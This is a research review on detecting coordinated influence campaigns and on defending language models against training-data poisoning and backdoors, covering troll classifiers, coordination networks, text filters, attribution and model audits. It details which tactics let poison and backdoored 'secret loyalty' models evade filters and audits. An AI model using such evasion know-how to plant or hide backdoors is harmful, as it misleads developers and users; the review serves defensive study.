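Researchers can test detectors on the accounts that platforms have exposed. Twitter published the tweets of accounts it removed for taking part in influence operations, and Reddit named 944 accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency. Researchers mix these accounts with ordinary ones and check how well a program tells them apart. Some programs analyze what an account writes, some look for traces that several accounts share, and others model what each account does on the site. Writing every text separately changes only the wording, so the other two signals should survive as long as each account does enough to leave a pattern.

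Most of these studies report one of two scores. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a program scores a random campaign account higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. High scores can mislead because researchers often test on equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. On a real site, where campaign accounts are rare, a program that had an F1 of 0.95 in such a test could still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

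### Classifiers that read the words

A content classifier turns each text into numbers, such as how often each word occurs. Newer ones use an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. In the simplest design, the program learns a weight for each number from labelled examples and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means the text resembles the campaign texts in the training examples.

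In an early test, Im and colleagues looked for Russian trolls that Twitter had missed. According to *TexTrolls* (2019), their model used an account's profile, its mix of languages and its stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". Stop words are a sensible clue to Russian speakers, because Russian has no articles, but they would not identify a hired native English speaker. *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020) summarizes what appears to be the same study and gives its data as 347,000 tweets by 2,200 trolls and 30 million tweets by 171,000 ordinary users.

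Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) tried to find accounts that were active later, on another platform or in a later campaign by the same sponsor. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, report F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.99 for this method, depending on the campaign and platform. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, point out two weaknesses. The method needs a set of already identified campaign accounts, and its "politically interested" comparison users were defined only as people who followed at least three politicians. Those users may not have been discussing the campaign's subjects, so a classifier could score well by recognising the subject.

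A classifier trained on one campaign's content would become less useful as campaigns change, because it is unlikely to recognise different content. Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2021) report in *TROLLMAGNIFIER* that the ten words most typical of Russian trolls on Reddit included "crypto", "police", "cop" and "trump", which would not help detect posts promoting a household product. Political campaigns also differ greatly from each other. Ferrara sorted the hostile tweets of seven operations by target. In the two operations attributed to Russia, 68% and 61% of these tweets attacked people for their identity, such as their religion or ethnicity. In the two Iranian operations, most attacked states and their foreign policy. In the two Venezuelan operations, 94% and 75% were partisan.

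The Korean study of news comments used a more general definition of trolling. Kim and colleagues labelled comments by whether the author seemed to be writing from abroad, whether the comment condemned or praised anyone, and which country it was about. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 hand-labelled comments, used it to label about 50,000 more, and trained a much smaller model on the results. On 1,000 hand-labelled test comments, the small model identified troll comments with an F1 of 0.93. The scores were similar after a language model paraphrased the comments.

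This is some evidence that a classifier can survive rewording, but much of the score probably came from the location marker attached to each comment. The model used that marker, which paraphrasing presumably left unchanged, to identify foreign authors almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.996. Its F1 was only 0.71 for identifying the country that a comment condemned, which it had to work out from the text. The classifier also marked comments as trolling far too readily to be relied on for single comments. Among the four million users whom the researchers did not end up flagging, it marked an average of 22% of each person's comments as trolling.

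Kim and colleagues added measures of behaviour to judge whole accounts, and reached an F1 of 0.94 on 70 known trolls and 81 ordinary users. The test was fairly easy because they kept only ordinary users with no troll-like comments in a sample of 20. The most useful measure was how often an account followed known trolls, and the next was how often it repeated itself, but careful writers with new accounts would do neither.

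### Networks of similar accounts

Ordinary users mostly act independently, so accounts that keep sharing the same unusual things may be working together. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this idea into a general method and applied it to five campaigns, including ones about the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency. It works roughly as follows:

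1. Choose a trace that accounts can share, such as a link, an image or a retweeted post, and record which accounts used each item.
2. Give rare items more weight than common ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest connections and look for clusters.

Later versions usually measure similarity with the cosine formula:

similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

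Here aᵢ is the number of times account A used item i, multiplied by log(all accounts / accounts that used item i), and bᵢ is the same for account B. Suppose there are 10,000 accounts, and A and B each post two links, a popular one posted by 5,000 accounts and a rare one posted by ten. Their similarity is 0.01 if they share only the popular link and 0.99 if they share only the rare one.

Timing can also be part of the trace. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group. The search linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

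Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, compared five traces on operations from six countries or groups of countries. Their data covered 9,663 operation accounts and about 159,000 ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags in the same periods. The table gives the average AUC for each trace, after the researchers tuned its cut-off, and the share of operation accounts with at least one connection.

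| Shared trace | AUC | Operation accounts with a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.72 | 44–94% |
| Retweets of the same posts | 0.69 | 58–94% |
| Sequences of hashtags | 0.68 | 17–82% |
| Very fast retweets | 0.62 | 11–71% |
| Similar text | 0.52 | 32–90% |

Text similarity was barely better than guessing, even though Luceri and colleagues compared embeddings, which can match texts that use different words. It connected up to 90% of an operation's accounts, so it probably did poorly because it also connected ordinary accounts. People who discuss the same event under the same hashtag say similar things. Every trace did worse with earlier researchers' cut-offs, and text scored 0.47.

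The researchers got better results by measuring how many other accounts each account resembled and how well connected those accounts were. An enthusiastic fan's account may closely resemble one other, but a campaign account tends to resemble dozens of others in the campaign. They also merged the five networks, connecting two accounts if they were connected in any of the five. The merged network included 84% to 97% of each operation's accounts, and the AUC rose to about 0.83 without any labelled examples. A classifier trained on labelled accounts' positions in this network reached an AUC of 0.94, with a precision of 0.96.

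These results may overstate how well the method works. The operation accounts had posted about 5,100 tweets each, while the researchers collected at most 100 from each ordinary account, averaging about 80. An account with about sixty times as many tweets has many more chances to have something in common with another account. The smallest operation had 33 accounts, but they had published 9.5 million tweets. A campaign with a few hundred texts would give the same software almost nothing to compare.

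### Paid writers who copy

Schoch and colleagues used a simpler test. They connected two accounts if both posted exactly the same message within a minute, or if both retweeted the same message within a minute at least ten times. In the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, the test found 74% of the accounts on average. For the Internet Research Agency's campaign in the United States, it found more than 80%, with false positives of around 1%.

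The comparison was stricter than in most of these studies because the ordinary users lived in the target country and tweeted about as often as the campaign accounts, and one set of them also used the campaign's hashtags. A genuine German campaign for Covid vaccination, in which influencers and other users openly coordinated, looked no more suspicious than these random samples. The test would be circular if Twitter had used similar methods to find the accounts, as it might have, but the South Korean accounts avoid this problem because they came from the secret service's laptops.

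Schoch and colleagues explain the copying with an idea from political science. The organiser wants every account to look like a real person, but the hired staff want to finish their shift with little effort. Checking everyone's work takes a lot of effort, so staff paste the same text into several accounts, and they mostly post during office hours. This is a good reason to expect copying in a troll farm, but it applies much less to two or three committed people who write their own posts, or to r/PoisonAI's members, who take part for fun.

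The test also depends on a fair amount of activity. The researchers excluded accounts with ten or fewer tweets, and the 50,000-tweet minimum is at least ten times the size of a low-volume campaign. The first rule detects nothing if every text is different, and the second detects only accounts that retweet together, which someone poisoning training data doesn't need to do.

Many campaigns still copy content, though. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023, and found 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts. The groups relied mainly on mass retweeting and pasted text, so duplicate removal and simple coordination checks are still worth having.

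However, the search had little chance of finding a careful group. For each trace, it included only accounts that had used at least five different items, such as links or images, and only items that at least five accounts had used. It also dropped accounts with few posts before making the comparison. The tweets are three years old, and few campaigns then had tools that could reword a message well.

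Coordination did not prove deception either. Elmas and colleagues checked 191 of the groups' most amplified posts and judged only 12 misleading. Those 12 were concentrated in three groups, while the other groups mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. A developer who deleted everything coordinated accounts wrote would remove a lot of sincere activism.

### Campaigns that the software has not seen

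A detector's score on a familiar campaign is a poor guide to how it will do on the next one. Vargas, Emami and Traynor found in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) that their classifier of coordinated activity did worse on legitimate communities and on campaigns that were not in its training data. Luceri and colleagues trained their model on accounts active up to a given year and tested it on accounts that joined later. By 2017, F1 was above 0.70 with almost perfect precision, so the model missed many accounts but rarely flagged a legitimate one. However, the new accounts often belonged to the same countries' operations as the training accounts.

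In a harder test, Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023), in *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, trained models on Twitter operations from two countries and tested them on a later campaign from a third. The models used the websites each account linked to and the account's position in a network connecting accounts that posted the same link within 100 minutes of each other. To stop the models from memorising old campaigns, the researchers removed the websites most typical of known operations. The table gives F1 scores for one of their models, a simple neural network.

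| Tested on | Trained on the same country's earlier campaign | Trained on the other two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| China | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Iran | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The model performed almost as well on a country's accounts when that country was left out of training, and slightly better for China. This is the best evidence in these studies that a detector can generalise. However, the ordinary accounts included many journalists, media outlets and academics, who may be easier to distinguish from trolls than the people trolls imitate. The method also needs accounts that post links, so it could not assess a kettle review that names the product without linking to anything.

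### What an account does

Schneider and colleagues tried to identify trolls one at a time, without comparing accounts. They described an account's situation at each step, such as having just received a reply that disagreed with it, and what it did next, such as starting a thread, commenting, replying or waiting. There were 12 situations and 6 actions. For each pair, they calculated

P(action | situation) = times the account took the action in that situation / times it was in that situation

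The resulting 72 numbers summarise how someone uses Reddit. Little of this summary depends on wording, although the researchers needed a language model to judge whether each reply agreed or disagreed.

The study compared 99 accounts from Reddit's list with an equal number of ordinary users. The best behavioural method had an F1 of 0.949, and a classifier that used embeddings of the accounts' posts had 0.912. The gap was much larger when the methods were given only an account's first three actions. The method based on the simple frequencies above then scored 0.914, and the text classifier 0.742. Trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas most newcomers began by replying to other people.

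The accounts in the test had taken more than three actions. Of the 944 that Reddit named, 797 had no activity left to collect. The researchers then dropped 48 of the remaining 147 because they had fewer than ten interactions, counting replies received. Those 48 would have been the closest match to a campaign that hardly uses each account.

The method consistently missed three accounts, which rarely started threads and mostly replied to others. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these may have been cover profiles, or that Reddit flagged them by mistake or from records such as network addresses. A poisoner who recommends a kettle in reply to strangers' questions would look like these accounts. Taking over real people's accounts also weakens the signal. In a simulation where the first half of an account's history came from its real owner, behaviour scored 0.861 and text 0.866. The study covers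 only one campaign, so it's unclear whether other troll farms behave the same way.

Saeed and colleagues studied how trolls interact with each other. Their program, TrollMagnifier, uses nine measures of a Reddit account. Three are the account's age, number of comments and number of posts. The other six count its interactions with known trolls, such as replying to them, commenting under the same posts or posting an article under the same title. The program therefore needs a list of known trolls. The accounts in the study were fairly active, averaging 21 comments and 42 posts each.

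The program had an F1 of 0.978 on 335 known trolls and 335 other accounts. The researchers then ran it on 53,763 accounts that had commented on a known troll's post or used the same title as one, and it flagged 1,248 of them. They found at least one further sign of trolling in 66% of the flagged accounts. Some of these signs were weak, such as deleting a post or using one of the ten typical words, which included "people" and "news". Only 298 of the flagged accounts, or 24%, had been suspended or deleted.

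If the error rate of about 2% in the first test applied equally to ordinary accounts, the program could produce nearly 1,200 false alarms among 53,763 accounts, almost as many as it flagged. It probably found some real trolls, because the flagged accounts' posts rose and fell with those of known trolls (a correlation of 0.5, against 0.07 for the rest). It may also have missed many. Two researchers read 20 accounts that the program had cleared, and one of them thought that two looked like trolls. At that rate across all cleared accounts, the program would have missed more than 5,000, though the sample is tiny and Saeed and colleagues treat the figure as an upper limit.

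### Reworded, staggered and quiet campaigns

All of these tests used campaigns that somebody had caught. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoided this problem by using a language model to write new campaigns. The researchers inserted these into a collection of real messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, without posting anything online. In a typical test, ten invented channels each published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts pushing a false claim. Over two weeks, that makes 140 or 560 campaign posts, about the size of the kettle campaign.

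The table compares a version of the campaign that suits each detector with one that doesn't.

| What the detector looks for | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts have no link | No use |
| Synchronised posting | All channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
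| Similar wording | Reworded claims about a named organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no name | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel | 1.00 | One a day, with vague claims | 0.87–0.94 |

Rewording the posts, staggering them and leaving out the link take the attacker almost no effort, and together they defeat the first three detectors. The detector that compares embeddings to find posts with similar meaning still found every campaign with four posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This looks much better than the near-chance result for similar text in the Twitter study. One likely reason is that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much of a channel's output matched other channels, so a large news channel with a few chance matches did not stand out.

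With one post a day, the AUC was still respectable, but at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to a campaign. Lowering the threshold to catch 80% of the quietest campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of real channels. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli channels, though there were only eight of those. Most of the real channels it flagged relay the same sources as each other.

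The one-post campaigns all made vague claims, so the study doesn't show whether a one-post campaign for a named product would be easier to find. It probably would be, because a made-up name is a rare item that its posts would share. One language model wrote all of the campaign's posts, so human writers might be harder to catch than these invented channels, but nobody has run the same test with people.

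Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated Telegram where language models wrote nearly all the ordinary posts. Every detector failed, and the AUC for similar meaning fell to about 0.6, mainly because the simulated ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones do. If people write more of their posts with AI, ordinary posts on real forums may also become more alike, which would make campaigns harder to detect by meaning.

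### What a training corpus leaves out

The stronger detectors all need data on who posted what, and most also need the time of each post or the user it replied to. Both Reddit studies used Pushshift, an archive that stored each comment as a separate record labeled with its thread and the comment it answered. A training corpus usually contains only plain text, perhaps with the page's address and the crawl date, which can be months after the post. Usernames and posting times may be visible on the original page, but text extraction tends to drop them or run them into the surrounding words. Records of who followed or retweeted whom are mostly missing from the page itself.

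Duplicate removal also destroys the evidence of copying, so a developer who wants to look for it has to do so before that step.

Similar meaning is the most promising signal from text alone, but the Telegram test had two advantages that a corpus lacks. It grouped posts by channel and compared only posts published within six hours of each other. A corpus of 260 million documents contains about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ pairs. If one ordinary pair in a billion matched by chance, there would be 34 million such matches, while 250 campaign texts form only 31,125 pairs among themselves.

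The table rates how well each signal works when a campaign varies its wording, uses each account once, or posts slowly. The ratings are partly judgement, because none of these studies ran its detector on a training corpus.

| Signal | Survives rewording? | Works if accounts post once? | Survives slow posting? | Computable from a crawled corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words typical of past campaigns | Partly | Yes, but weak | Yes | Yes |
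| Identical text | No | Yes | Yes, if there is no time limit | Yes, before duplicate removal |
| Similar meaning | Yes | Untested | Poorly | Yes, with many chance matches |
| Shared links | Yes | Weakly | Yes, if there is no time limit | Only if extraction keeps the links |
| Shared retweets | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Synchronised posting | Yes | No | No | Rarely, because posting times are missing |
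| Sequence of actions | Mostly | No | Probably | Only with account and thread records |
| Contact with known trolls | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only with account and thread records |

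## Tests of filters that judge the text alone

A developer who has only plain text can screen it before training, rewrite it, or train on it and then examine the model. Tests of these defences measure how much of the poison a defence finds and how much of the planted behaviour remains afterwards. A filter can catch nine poisoned texts in ten and still leave enough to plant the behaviour. Rewriting every text doesn't identify the poison but may weaken it. Several of the tests used varied, natural-sounding text, mostly written by language models, but none used posts that people had written separately to push one claim.

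### Filters that look for odd text

Duplicate removal catches templated pages but misses pages written separately. A perplexity filter flags text that is hard to predict, so it should work well against the gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues but poorly against fluent writing.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, tested ONION, a filter of this kind that looks for words that disrupt the flow of a text. They planted backdoors in four adapters, which are small add-ons that fit an open model to a particular task. A fixed sentence triggered two of the backdoors, and a topic triggered the other two. One of the topic backdoors made a chatbot write offensive answers about Joe Biden, and the other made a medical chatbot recommend a certain drug to basketball players. ONION found 5% of the trigger samples for one sentence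 backdoor and 3% for the other, but none for the topic backdoors, since a question about Joe Biden, for example, contains no odd words.

Outlier filters learn what most of a dataset looks like and flag the texts that fit worst. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three of them on the kind of fine-tuning data that developers collect from users. The poison was meant to make the fine-tuned model leak other users' questions. Each poisoned example asked for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and gave an ordinary maths question as the answer. When 100 of the 5,140 examples were poisoned, one model reproduced 8.4% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

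The researchers ran each filter on the prompts, the responses, and both together. They set each filter to flag the oddest 2% of texts, which was the true share of poison, a figure a real developer would not know. They also had a language model judge whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as in the tests of troll detectors.

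| Filter | Prompts | Responses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| AI judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the ten tests found no poison. The best one had a precision of 37% and a recall of 39%. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would score about 2% on both measures, so this was far better than chance, but it still missed most of the poison. Furukawa and Oprea measured only detection and did not retrain their models on the filtered data. The poison's effect would probably have survived, because 50 poisoned examples often worked about as well as 100, and this filter would have left about 60 of 100.

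The poisoned prompts were less natural than these scores suggest. They all followed one template, and judging by the published scores, only about five distinct ones were left after the researchers removed duplicates and ran the filters on what remained. A developer who counted repeated prompts before removing duplicates might have spotted the campaign easily, so these results are weak evidence about poisoned texts that differ from each other throughout.

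### Poison that never mentions its subject

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues described a much harder case. They told a model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it answer 52,000 general requests in as few words as possible. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the subject, using about 100 search patterns and an AI judge that rated each answer three times. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. One answer in the UK set defined an API as "A software intermediary."

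Models fine-tuned on these answers still picked up the preference. When the researchers asked them in 50 ways to name a favourite, they named the planted subject 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean answers. Unlike the subliminal learning described earlier, the effect transferred between unrelated models.

The researchers tested defences in two settings. In the basic setting, the defender knew only that someone might have poisoned the data, while in the oracle setting, the defender knew the method and the target. The word-frequency filter removed examples containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset, which in the oracle setting was a clean version of the same data. The basic AI judge searched 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and removed whatever matched them, while the oracle judge received a full description of the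 attack. The paraphrasing defence used another model to rewrite every answer. In the sixth condition, the researchers removed a tenth of the examples at random for comparison.

| Defence | Setting | Poisoned examples flagged | Planted subject named afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Comparison | 10% | 55.7% |
| Word frequency | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | 51.6% |
| Word frequency | Oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 52.8% |
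| AI judge | Basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53.3% |
| AI judge | Oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Same in both | Flags nothing | 35.9% |

The filters failed at detection. The basic word-frequency filter also flagged 3.6% of clean examples, and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so a flag was almost useless for telling whether an example was poisoned. Paraphrasing reduced the effect of the poisoning by about a third but did not identify any poisoned examples.

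Five further defences did little better. Four looked for outliers or clusters among embeddings, and after each one GPT-4.1 Mini still named the planted subject between 30% and 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, an advantage few defenders would have. It completely removed the preference for Stalin, but the model still named Catholicism 34% of the time, the United Kingdom 36% and Reagan 56%.

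The same kinds of filter worked when each poisoned text contained something to recognise. Both the word-frequency filter and the AI judge caught every example of a standard backdoor whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". In another test, the poisoned examples used flower names as a code for the answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge given a description of the code caught all 1,035 poisoned examples and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones. By contrast, no single answer in the UK set was pro-British. Draganov and colleagues suspect the preference came from subtle patterns of wording and framing across the whole dataset.

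Posts that openly state a claim are easier to find, but only if the developer knows what to look for. A review that praises the Harrow kettle names the kettle, so a judge told about the campaign could find almost every post, as could a simple word search. A developer in the basic setting has no reason to suspect that kettle over millions of other products.

The share of poisoned examples was also far higher than in a small campaign, since every example in the main datasets was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poison, with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A few hundred such texts would probably do nothing in a web corpus. The attack is a more realistic threat to a developer who buys a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier.

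### What AI judges and human readers notice

An AI judge does better when the poison is openly alarming. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician. Language models wrote the poisoned conversations, which varied in style and in how they escalated. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 random conversations from each training mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

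When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was. Lamerton and Roger argue that finding even one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable for a dataset of this size.

However, two innocent conversations in each sample of 100 also received the top rating, which suggests a false positive rate of about 2%, far too high for a web corpus. The judge also screened for encouragement to violence, so it would not flag praise for a kettle.

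No test found so far has asked people to pick planted posts out of training data. The nearest is a small study by Chen and colleagues, who showed 34 students sets of five inputs, with a trigger in one input per set. The students picked the input they thought was backdoored, judging only by how natural it seemed. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The students did worse than chance on both trigger topics. For one of the two trigger sentences, a command in capital letters unrelated to the surrounding text, 97% of them chose correctly. When the researchers replaced it with a sentence that fitted the context, accuracy fell to 44%. The students found a reworded version of the other trigger sentence 24% of the time, which is close to chance.

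The students judged prompts meant to trigger an existing backdoor, not posts meant to plant one, and each backdoor appeared in only one task. Scores below chance probably mean that a clean input happened to look odder than the triggering prompt. Still, the result fits the evidence from Zhanggong that people are bad at guessing which posts are planted.

### Looking for what the poisoned examples share

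The strongest filtering results come from models trained on pictures with captions. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *TraceGuard* that poisoned examples should have something in common, even if each looks natural, because they must all push the model in the same direction. Their filter, TraceGuard, measures six possible traces of this. One is a phrase that recurs across many captions. Another is a caption that becomes more like those of similar pictures when the filter deletes a phrase from it.

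The filter combines these measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top tenth. It does not need to know how much poison there is. To make its first estimate of the share to remove, p, it looks for the highest value of

score(p) = p × (c − 2)

Here c is the average count among the examples the filter would remove, minus the average among the rest. If the most suspicious 5% have an average count of 4.0 and the others 0.3, c is 3.7 and the score is 0.085. If widening the group to 10% lowers the averages to 2.8 and 0.2, the score falls to 0.06, so the filter chooses the smaller group. It then checks whether a shared phrase, or a sharp drop in one of the measures, picks out a better group.

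Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In models trained on the filtered data, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases and at most 10% in 17, although one of those attacks had barely worked to begin with.

Detecting most of the poison did not always reduce its effect. In one attack on image captions, the filter removed 91% of the poison, but the few examples it missed were enough to keep the attack working, and the success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. When the researchers removed all of the poison in a separate test, the rate fell to 1.6%.

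Li and colleagues also tested attackers who had full knowledge of the filter and two, four or eight ways of phrasing the key text. The filter still caught all the poison in two attacks. In a third, two alternative phrasings cut the share it caught to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Varying both pictures and text hid almost all the poison in one attack, but reduced its success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%.

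This method has trouble with small campaigns. For one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%, and a campaign of 250 posts in a web corpus would have a much lower rate, closer to one in a million. The filter also removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets, and 20% in a clean dataset drawn from several sources.

Most of the six measures compare a caption with a picture, so they can't be applied to forum posts without changes. The count of recurring phrases could be applied directly. It might, for example, find the name of an invented kettle in posts that otherwise have little in common, but it might also find the name of any genuine new product.

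### Tracing an answer back to its source

Data attribution starts from a bad answer that someone has already noticed and estimates which training examples made it more likely. A simple version compares gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model's parameters:

influence(z) ≈ η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(a)

Here z is a training example, a is the bad answer, L is the model's loss (its error in predicting a text), and η is the learning rate. The dot product is positive when a training step on z also makes the bad answer more likely.

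*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested attribution on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 (5%) of them poisoned. The poisoned prompts began with the token "TY" and led to answers with a changed sentiment. The paper's own method, RepT, traces gradients through the model's internal representations of a text. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, it identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Older gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

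This is a very good result for a developer who already has a suspicious answer. But every poisoned example shared the same token, so the test does not show how well the method would link differently worded texts. The poison rate was also thousands of times higher than in a small web campaign, and scoring hundreds of millions of documents would take much more computation.

Muhamed and colleagues explain that common attribution methods are additive, meaning that they estimate a group's effect by summing its members' scores. These methods could also miss posts that matter only in combination, like the first two in the set of four described earlier.

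If the model has started praising the Harrow kettle, the developer can search the corpus for the name. Attribution would be more useful when the bad answer shares no words with the training text that caused it, as with the preference for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues did not test attribution on their poison.

### Auditing a finished model

An auditor may not have the training data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested what an auditor could find without it, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor had each model's weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but did not know the trigger or whether the model was poisoned.

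The simplest search worked best. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into roughly 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The researchers had made sure the trigger was among the candidates, so a real search would be harder. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

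Even the top-ranked candidate could be a false lead. In one model, 97% of random tokens already produced the bad behaviour. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most false leads by measuring how strongly a candidate weakened the link between the behaviour and the model's parameters.

One group of models is much closer to belief poisoning. Claude wrote varied questions about Elon Musk, including comparisons and passing references, and paired them with negative answers. Models trained on this data were negative about Musk in 55% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. The trigger was the subject itself, so there was no special word for a token search to find. An auditor who suspected that Musk was the target could ask the model about him, but without that suspicion would have to try a long list of names.

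A developer could automate that list, but detecting a shift as small as the one left in the Citroën experiment would take thousands of answers per name. A stronger backdoor may be easier to detect. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to various phrases for Joe Biden, it also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore find some backdoors by testing similar names.

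Lamerton and Roger used five questioning techniques to try to expose their disloyal models, which encouraged the user in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour. The techniques found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, they succeeded at most 17% of the time, or at most 3% for models trained on more diluted poison. Petri, an automated auditing tool, could not reliably distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones unless it was given both the politician and the kind of conversation that triggered the behaviour.

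Direct questions worked better on Draganov and colleagues' models, but did not reliably reveal what had been planted. When the models that had learned to prefer Reagan were asked about topics such as their loyalties, an AI judge found their answers suspicious 100% of the time, compared with 30% for a clean model. But the judge correctly identified a planted preference in at most 60% of cases, and in none for one of the four models. When the preference appeared only after a trigger, the judge flagged 0% to 80% of cases as suspicious, depending on the model, and never recognised a backdoor.

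An auditor who reads the weights directly doesn't have to guess what question to ask the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152 or more. The method doesn't run the suspect model, but it needs the original model from before fine-tuning, which the auditor has to trust. If the poison was already in the pretraining data, no clean original exists.

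The type of trigger matters here too. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that inspected only the weights, and it found none of their poisoned adapters. A second detector, which examined the model's internal processing, found 72% and 89% of the adapters with trigger sentences, but only 22% and 25% of those with trigger topics. The researchers had designed these adapters to avoid detection, so ordinary poisoned adapters might be easier to find.

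### Weakening poison without finding it

A developer can also try to reduce the effect of poison that filters miss. Training on clean data sometimes does this, as in the Llama experiments of Souly and colleagues. But it barely weakened the agent backdoor planted through ordinary prose, and it can strengthen some triggers.

Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of the model. They expected a backdoor to occupy a small part of the network, so that removing half of the network's components would damage the backdoor more than the model's general ability. This worked fairly well for backdoors that stopped a model refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, one type of component, cut the backdoors' average success rate from 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type cut it to 7%. But scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter, which is a large loss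 for most developers.

It did not work for backdoors that made answers negative. These backdoors weakened no faster than the model's general knowledge. When the researchers removed 90% of the components, the models scored no better than guessing on the knowledge test, yet the backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

Rewriting the training data harms the model less, but it is poorly suited to removing planted opinions. A good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning, so a planted post that openly praises a kettle will still praise it after rewriting. That probably explains why planted opinions survived rewriting much better than triggers did in the tests by Graf and colleagues.

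## Defences that use the source, the author and the date

The wording of a Harrow kettle review may not show whether a marketer or a happy customer wrote it, but the account that posted it and that account's other activity might. Some defences therefore rely on provenance, the record of where a text came from, who posted it and when. Websites have the fullest records, so most of the evidence on how well these defences work comes from them.

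### What Wikipedia and Reddit catch

Wikipedia expects each person to use one account but doesn't enforce this technically, as *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) explains. A sockpuppet is an extra account that someone runs to deceive others, for example to fake a majority in a dispute. Editors who suspect a sockpuppet argue their case before an administrator. Specially authorised administrators, called checkusers, can also look up the accounts' network addresses.

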